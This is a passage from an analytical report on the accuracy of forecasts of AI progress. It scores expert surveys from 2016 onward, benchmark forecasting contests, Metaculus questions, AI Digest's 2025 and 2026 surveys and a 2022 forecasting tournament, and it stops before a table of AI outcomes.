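Levermore first gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. He then changed his mind about two tasks, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining a machine's moves in a game, and the score rose to 0.21. He had no other group to compare the researchers with, so he created hypothetical ones by shifting all the researchers' dates. Making the dates later by a factor of 1.5 gave a score of 0.27, and making them earlier by the same factor gave 0.29. A factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. He concluded that the researchers had been "in general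 pretty accurate".

The penalties for shifting the dates are probably smaller than that. Recalculating from his published medians and rounding rule gives 0.23 for both smaller shifts, 0.24 for the large shift later and 0.25 for the large shift earlier. The real dates still score best, by a small margin.

### Comparison with the base rate

Levermore also compared the researchers' score of 0.21 with the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. That score is easy to beat when most of the tasks did not happen. Ten of the 32 did, or 31%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, only slightly worse than the researchers' unrounded 0.2125. Nobody knew the base rate in 2016, but giving every task the same chance, anywhere between 20% and 40%, would have scored below 0.23.

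So the researchers had almost no edge over someone who could not tell one task from another. In Murphy's decomposition, discrimination improved their score by 0.021, but calibration error worsened it by 0.018. Nearly three quarters of the discrimination came from one task, playing poker well enough to win the World Series, the only one they were 90% sure of.

Levermore's rounding did not hide any skill in the forecasts. He thought it had treated the researchers unfairly, and it does turn many forecasts of about 15% or 30% into 10%. But drawing straight lines between the published dates, instead of rounding, gives a score of 0.22.

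Another comparison he ran is more favorable to the researchers. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. That was a single shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is 0.27. With 32 tasks and one dominant success, this is modest evidence that the researchers could rank tasks by difficulty.

The close match between nine tasks expected and ten done also depended on two errors cancelling out. Levermore noticed that AI had moved faster than forecast in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. On the straight-line reading, the researchers expected about four of the ten game-playing and robotics tasks to be done, but only poker was. They expected about five of the other 22 to be done, and nine were. Such patterns are easy to find after the event, and the numbers are small. Still, the accurate total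 would not have helped a policymaker much in judging whether machines would replace warehouse workers or copywriters first.

### Disputed judgements

The judgment on a single task can change the score noticeably. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks. If he had judged that it could, the researchers' score would have been 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for the matching base rate.

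StarCraft was debatable because DeepMind's program had beaten nearly all human players but not the very best. The Python task allowed the system only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas the language models of 2023 had been trained on a lot of human-written code.

A more general difficulty is that the researchers were estimating when tasks would be feasible, whether or not any laboratory attempted them, but Levermore could only see what laboratories had done. For example, the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best human players at Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, within four years and a 90% chance within six. No AI had publicly done so by February 2023, but few well-funded laboratories seem to have tried. Levermore counted the task as not done, so his total is probably too low, and some of the researchers'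 apparent mistakes about games may come from misjudging what laboratories would find interesting.

### Ten years on

Levermore expected the number of forecasts that could be scored to roughly double in another five years. Nobody appears to have published a full scoring at the ten-year mark, but the outcomes of some tasks are clear enough without one. The forecasts here combine both groups of respondents, so they differ slightly from the medians Levermore used.

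| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |

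These five were selected as fairly clear cases, not at random, so they cannot be used to score the whole survey.

The poker date is July 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. For the essay, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, which includes essays. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, where the best human entrant scored 90.

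The forecasts were off by years for games and robotics and by decades for the Putnam competition. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because as of 2026 a forecast of 2019 can't yet have been more than seven years too early.

Besides their median estimate, the researchers gave 2031 as the date by which AI had a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants, so they gave less than a 10% chance to AI doing it as early as it did. But one very early success among 32 tasks is weak evidence that they underestimated progress in general.

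Researchers surveyed later had far more evidence to go on, and they gave earlier dates for mathematics. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 and published both rounds in a journal article, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In the earlier preprint of the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents put publishable theorems 22 years away, in about 2045, and a solution to a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, in about 2050. The 2016 respondents had put publishable theorems at 2059. The 2023 respondents also gave AI at least an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years, which moved the forecast from 2050 to 2033 or earlier, much closer to the actual date of 2025.

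### Asking for a year or for a probability

The 2016 survey asked two groups of researchers logically equivalent questions about HLMI, and their answers differed. In the group asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the median answer was 40 years. If that were right, the chance of HLMI within 40 years would be 50%, but the median answer in the group asked for that chance was 30%.

Grace's team randomly assigned people to the two versions, so a difference in who answered cannot explain the gap. The gap is a framing effect, and it has appeared in every round of the survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people asked for a number of years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years.

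Nobody knows which version of the question gives better forecasts, so the team averages the two with equal weight. Their headline date therefore falls between the two groups' answers, and it would have been different if they had asked only one version. The disagreement also means that researchers as a body cannot be well calibrated about HLMI in both formats.

The effect is less regular for narrow tasks. Levermore compared the two question formats on ten of them and found that asking for a probability gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, the years group gave a 50% chance within ten years and the probability group gave 27.5%. His Brier score covers only the years group. The probability group's ten-year answers could be scored from 2026, and on tasks like the song they would get a different score for the same event.

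*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must also use judgement, first in fitting a continuous curve to each person's three answers and then in combining the curves. Grace's team used gamma distributions for the individual curves and averaged them. This gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, five years later than the median of the raw answers from the years group.

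For the narrow tasks, the method of combining forecasts matters more. The combined curves gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, compared with 28 on the medians that Levermore tabulated. Fifteen of those 28 medians were exactly ten years, which suggests that many respondents chose a round number. Anyone who now scores the survey at its ten-year mark will have to decide whether the researchers predicted 20 successes or 28.

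### Every task, but not every job

Forecasts differed much more between tasks and occupations than between the two question formats. Some researchers answered a question about "full automation of labour" instead of HLMI, meaning the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the average curve reached 50% after 45 years for HLMI and after 122 years for full automation.

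An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. The answers about particular jobs are just as hard to reconcile with the HLMI forecasts. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, but those asked about jobs did not expect machines to be able to replace AI researchers for 109 years.

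Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. People might picture employers slowly adopting the machines, even though the questions asked what machines could do and later rounds explicitly told respondents to ignore adoption. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

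The order of the questions may matter too. Before they gave a date for full automation, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought of the hardest case is likely to give a later date. If so, it is unclear which answer deserves more trust, because thinking of hard cases may correct a careless first guess or make people too cautious.

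The 2023 round also used a third approach. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level ability since they entered it, and the team extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

### The thirteen-year shift

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
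| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the 2022 survey closed in August and before the next one opened in October 2023.

The shift was too large to be sampling error. The 2023 survey drew from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Both rounds used both question formats, so the framing effect, though larger than the shift, cannot have caused it.

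A single large jump like this is not evidence that the researchers' earlier forecasts were faulty, provided that the news behind it was surprising. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should not be able to predict which way their next forecast will move, because if they could, they should already have changed their current one.

The thirteen-year shift also sounds larger than the underlying change in belief, because when a probability curve rises slowly, a small change in probability moves its midpoint by many years. In 2022 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points puts the chance by 2047 at about a third. A year later it was a half, which is a reasonable response to the evidence after the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

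The forecasts for narrow tasks changed less. The 50% dates for the 32 original tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 becoming earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than a decade away, so their dates had less room to move. Compared with 2016, however, 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare had moved later. That might mean researchers had learned from their early misses on games and robotics. The shift to later dates is partly an artefact, because someone answering in 2023 cannot name a date in 2020, even for a task a machine has already done.

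On balance, the jump looks like learning, and researchers' conflicting answers to equivalent questions are better evidence of poor calibration. It is unknown whether researchers moved their HLMI date far enough in 2023. HLMI's absence doesn't yet count against the forecasts from any of the three rounds, since only the 2016 round's 10% date has passed.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 it said the results were coming soon, but it does not seem to have published them. Newer expert timelines, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), come from a different panel that answered different questions.

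### Who answered

A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which summarised the 2023 results, objected that 85% of the researchers contacted had not taken part. Those who see little to worry about in AI might never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. The objection was mainly to the estimates of human extinction, but a similar one applies to the predicted dates.

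Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, which gave people with no strong views a reason to answer. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left because the questions annoyed them. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but most of them had probably not yet reached a question that mentioned extinction.

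She also looked at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part because the subject mattered to them, and their median estimate of the extinction risk was the same as that of all respondents. This is the strongest part of her reply, but it concerns risk, not timing. The only check for timing is weaker. In 2023, just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts cannot have made up much of the sample.

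In 2023, people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also underrepresented. This probably had little effect on the dates, because neither seniority nor citations had a detectable relationship with HLMI forecasts. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others and were somewhat less likely to respond, but correcting for this would make the overall date less than a year earlier.

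## Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead, 2021 to 2025

Scoring the 2016 survey took years of waiting and many judgement calls about whether AI could do a task. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, because each one is for a specific test and date, and laboratories usually publish the results. Since 2021, several groups have forecast such scores about a year ahead.

### Steinhardt's contest

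In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central estimates.

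| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above it |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

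If the ranges had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more misses out of four would have been about 5%. But both misses were on results that language models produced, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. Forecasters expected it to nearly double in the first year, then reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Google's Minerva model almost reached the 2025 forecast in 2022.

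Google published that result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Benchmark records jump like this whenever a laboratory publishes, and forecasters can allow for it only by giving a wide range. They had some warning of such jumps, because scores on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

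The forecasters may have done poorly because the average payout was only about $20 a question and Hypermind's software limited how wide some ranges could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety used software without that limit and gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

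### What researchers expected

Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, had expected even slower progress. In 2021 he wrote that the forecast of 52% by 2025 seemed wild to him and that he was unsure whether the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse, since he thought he expected somewhat faster progress than most. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But no researchers had registered forecasts in advance, so this account of their expectations is mostly an impression from conversations.

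In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. By that date the MATH record had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record had reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better. The range from Hypermind's forecasters included the MATH result, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low, even though they answered a month later.

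Steinhardt's reasoning also held up fairly well. He had listed ways MATH scores might improve and could easily imagine a gain of 14 points; the actual gain was about 18. The main thing he missed was that larger models would also be trained on more data.

Steinhardt then took a more favorable view of experts, partly because he thought the AI specialists in a tournament that year had forecast these two benchmarks better than the superforecasters had. The poor expert forecasts he had considered a year earlier came from hallway conversations. Experts seemed to do better when they wrote down numbers and had some incentive to be right. Steinhardt acknowledged that people who volunteer a forecast may also be unusually well informed, so his own success is weak evidence of how well researchers in general forecast.

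### Metaculus's record on AI

Four benchmarks are too few to establish a general tendency. In 2023, Metaculus analysed all 152 of its resolved questions on AI, which ranged from technical progress to legislation and company strategy. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. On the 88 numerical questions, the community beat a flat forecast that treated all values in a question's range as equally likely. Its continuous ranked probability score, rescaled to each question's range, was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for the flat forecast.

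An earlier analysis concluded that the yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance, based on a subset of questions on which they scored 0.237. In reply, Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities as the community, and found that this forecaster would score worse than the community's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The community's score is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out a fairly large error, and the simulation treated the outcomes as independent. As with the 2016 survey, a score of 0.25 is easy to beat if most of the questions resolved the same way.

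Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 AI questions in 2019 for a Metaculus tournament with prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved and found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate. But the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though the error was small enough that it could be chance. These opposite errors cancelled out, much as the 2016 researchers' errors did.

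Prieto was cautious about concluding that AI does better on tests than people expect and has less effect on the world. The computing questions included the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

The tournament's average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. The log score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability density a forecast gave the true value and the density a flat forecast would have given it. Higher is better, and zero means no better than flat. Confident misses lower the score sharply, and the tournament had some. When its forecasters expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and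 50th.

The gap between 0.70 and 2.17 exaggerates how badly the forecasters did. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, so the forecasters had less information than is usual on Metaculus. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat a flat one, and even a perfect forecaster doesn't beat a flat forecast every time. For the sum of two dice, the true probabilities score better than a flat forecast on only two thirds of throws, because the flat forecast gives more probability to unlikely totals such as 2 and 12.

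Prieto also looked at a smaller set of AI questions from 2019 and 2020, answered by a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average log score was 1.77, and they showed no bias in either direction. But only 11 of those questions were numerical, and they may have been easier.

### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, invited people to make forecasts about AI in 2025. According to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people answered between 30 November and 20 January. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's Twitter account, mailing list or contacts, and some were well-known AI forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience of AI, and that four fifths of those had five years or less.

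Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad. The 2030 date is not directly comparable with the 2047 date from the latest large survey of researchers, because AI Digest asked about every *cognitive* task but not physical work. Still, these respondents expected faster progress than most people in the field, and worse effects from it.

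Respondents forecast scores on five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 means matching a strong human solution. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix real software faults, Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld covers ordinary computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. Respondents could give an 80% range for each answer, and roughly a third did.

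| Question | Known score or value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
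| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median benchmark forecasts look accurate, especially for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two of them only barely, so forecasters underestimated progress slightly, if at all, except on Cybench and OSWorld.

Some of the results are less exact than they look. Gemini 3 Pro's record RE-Bench score was based on only five of the seven problems, and stronger, untested models might have beaten it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the record was set on a somewhat different version of the test from the one the forecasters considered.

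### Accurate medians and calibrated ranges

An accurate median forecast doesn't show that the individual forecasters were calibrated. Suppose five people forecast scores of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, each with a range of five points either way, and the result is 40.7%. The median is off by only 0.7 points, but just one of the five ranges contains the result. The group was overconfident, which readers can't see if only the median is reported.

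Something similar happened with FrontierMath. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% was so close to the result because the survey pooled the two groups. If more people had answered early, the overall median would have been much too low.

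The respondents' ranges are better evidence of calibration. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. The OSWorld figure may depend on an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected. On revenue and public concern together, only about 65% of the ranges contained the result, so respondents were overconfident on those questions.

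However, the 684 benchmark ranges are much weaker evidence than 684 forecasts of separate outcomes would be. All 132 ranges for FrontierMath, for example, were checked against the same score. The data also include only people who chose to give a range, and they may have been more careful than those who didn't.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts, for instance on FrontierMath, but were no more accurate than those with later dates. Their average score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading would put AI on course for HLMI in 2030, since the group as a whole was about right on benchmarks and gave that year as its median. The results do not support this reading, because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks at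 least as well, and people who expect the same scores can disagree by decades about what those scores mean for work outside the test.

### Stale starting points

Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench and revenue, and in both cases the survey gave respondents an outdated starting point. AI Digest told them that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, an error of 10 points instead of 20. According to Epoch AI, some people also thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might alarm regulators.

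The revenue question gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based partly on figures for August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the three companies' revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to the later figure. The low starting value therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest arose because forecasters underestimated sales growth, which was by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

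Misreading the question seems to have mattered less. The question was about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so anyone who forecast the whole year's sales instead would have answered too low. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she made this mistake when she predicted $17 billion. But she got that figure by multiplying the starting value she had been given, so she would probably have given the same answer if she had understood the question.

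On SWE-bench, by contrast, forecasts were too high, and the starting point may again be part of the reason. OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for o3, and some respondents extrapolated from it. AI Digest later excluded that score because the model had five attempts at each problem. Under the survey's rules, the record in December 2024 was about 62%, so a forecast of 88% required much more progress than people thought.

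### Risk levels and public concern

The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the level for model autonomy would, and both did. They gave a 30% chance that the level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI also counts this rise as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the condition of giving meaningful help to people with basic training. Biology experts and superforecasters had been similarly surprised in a separate study. The forecast for a fourth category, persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

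Scored as one forecaster's answers, the three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Without the weapons question, the score would be 0.14. The result therefore depends on how that question was resolved, which is debatable. OpenAI had replaced the old risk categories by the time GPT-5.2 appeared, and in mid-2025 AI Digest had expected to leave the question unresolved for that reason.

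The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise to 2%, but it reached about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a small round number without much thought. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make the subject a higher national priority, which hadn't happened by the end of 2025.

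### How forecasts for 2026 are doing

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, ran a second survey that closed on 25 January 2026. It asked about benchmarks, revenue, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion. The forecasts are for 31 December, so nobody can score them yet. Cotra published her own forecasts for several of the same quantities in January, and traders on Manifold, a prediction market, bet on copies of the survey's questions. Those forecasts can be compared with results so far this year.

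One of the quantities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single number. It stood at 154 when Cotra forecast 169 for the end of the year. In April the prices in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by August the index was at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. At that rate it would finish near 167, a little below Cotra's forecast and well below the traders' median, although a single strong model could still change that.

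On software tasks, progress was faster than Cotra expected. The testing organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes about half the time, in hours of a human expert's work. The longest time horizon in January was just under five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published in March, she explained that the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours and that she had raised her forecast in case progress had sped up. By then she already considered the raised forecast too low. That month, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* expected the horizon to double about every four months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reported faster progress in AI coding than the group had expected.

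So a forecaster can slightly overestimate one measure of AI capability and greatly underestimate another in the same year. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, had assumed faster progress than either measure showed. By August the group estimated that actual progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

Cotra also forecast whether AI would do ten specific tasks by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She reviewed these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had done two of the easier five, finishing a Pokémon game and earning a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably do a third, producing a simple visual novel. She thought AI had in effect managed one of the harder five, a publishable mathematics paper, but not the others, which included organising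 a wedding. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. More than four months of the year remained, so the unfinished tasks could not yet be counted as misses.

Forecasters may be underestimating revenue again. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies was $110 billion by December, 3.6 times the 2025 figure. In August the AI Futures Project assumed that the leading developer's revenue was growing five to seven times a year. If the three companies' combined revenue grew fivefold, it would reach about $150 billion, still within Cotra's 20th-to-80th percentile range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Public concern had hardly changed on the poll used in the 2025 survey, and the Project called this the biggest error in its own scenario. It wondered whether the poll was a poor measure, since AI seemed to be on people's minds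 more than it had been a year earlier. The 2026 survey added a question on whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In April, prices in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* implied a lead of about 14 percentage points for the drawbacks.

### Why the benchmark forecasts improved

Forecasters in 2025 had much more evidence than those in 2021. When Hypermind's forecasters considered MATH in 2021, researchers had tried only a few models on it, and no one had yet used the methods that later raised scores quickly. By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen scores on a series of benchmarks rise from very low to near the maximum in a few years, and they knew how badly earlier forecasts had missed. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd both forecast well in the year after the MATH surprise, which suggests that people had learned from it, but Hypermind's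 second failure on MMLU shows that not everyone had.

Part of the improvement comes from differences in the questions. A score that starts at 60% or 70% can rise by at most 40 points, so forecasters could not have underestimated SWE-bench by nearly as much as MATH. The respondents also differed in background. Hypermind's participants were general forecasters, while most of AI Digest's respondents had some experience of AI and expected rapid progress, a bias that makes forecasts more accurate when progress is rapid. The two groups answered different questions, so the surveys can't show how much of the improvement came from expertise. Five benchmarks in one year also provide little independent evidence, because their scores tend to rise together.

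Forecasts of real-world effects had fewer of these advantages. AI companies' revenue had a short history, and the public learned of it through scattered reports. The 2025 revenue forecast was wrong because it started from an old figure and underestimated growth. The risk levels depended on how OpenAI defined and judged them. The poll on public concern measured something so rare that a forecast four times too high would still be only 2% of Americans.

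The errors on real-world effects also had no consistent direction, so forecasters can't fix them by always adjusting upwards or downwards. In Prieto's analysis, economic indicators were slightly below the forecasts. In 2025, revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, but public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. Even the benchmark forecasts depend on trends that may change. According to an April 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, three of four measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated, driven by reasoning models. Forecasts that extended the older, slower trend would have been too low on those three.

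## The 2022 forecasting tournament with experts, superforecasters and the public

Most of the people who forecast benchmark scores for 2025 had some experience of AI, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether expertise helped. A 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions over the same months. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

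### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that during the COVID-19 pandemic he and Tetlock noticed people claiming to have seen it coming, but could find no systematic survey of what experts thought about catastrophic risks. The team then spent about six months defining its questions, because people had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

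The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as its subjects. The experts typically worked on one of these subjects in a university department, research laboratory or think tank. Two analysts judged applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

The tournament had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who summarised some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but Rose Hadshar, who did the same for the forecasts of AI timelines, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's count must be right, because a table by Hadshar and the institute on AI risk lists answers from 88 superforecasters. The same table lists answers from only about 30 AI experts. Karger said there were about ten nuclear experts.

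*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) describes how participants in the four-stage tournament went from working alone to debating in mixed teams. Everyone first submitted individual forecasts. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged teams debated again and submitted new forecasts. Each team also wrote up its strongest arguments, including those for forecasts higher and lower than its own median.

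The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. Answers for later dates, such as 2100, would come too late to base prizes on, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for those questions, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

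Reciprocal scoring rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, in the hope that those who do this well are also good at predicting events. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They also tended to be more sceptical of fast progress. On the AI questions that have since resolved, superforecasters were less accurate than experts despite their better reciprocal scores.

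The debates changed few minds. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave practical reasons. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply. Another doubted that written comments were good enough for discussing such complicated subjects. A reader of the full report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

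### The comparison sample of graduates

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. They answered some of the same questions but did not explain their forecasts. This report counts them as laypeople, though they are better educated than the general public.

Their answers about the distant future suggest that many gave the questions little thought. The median date for human extinction was the year 2500, but the median estimate of future births was only 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take about 70 years. Williams points out that even if birth rates fell steeply, at least 10 billion more people would be born before 2200. The two medians may come from different people, so they don't prove that any one person gave inconsistent answers. A commenter on Williams's post suggested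 that people had imagined one or two ways for humanity to end and then guessed a year.

Unlike the graduates, tournament participants also had months to revise their forecasts, colleagues to argue with and money at stake. If the graduates did worse, those advantages would explain some of the difference.

### Four results in AI

In 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. (Clancy counts 59 questions, presumably because many of them asked about several dates.) They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group put on four AI outcomes that occurred:

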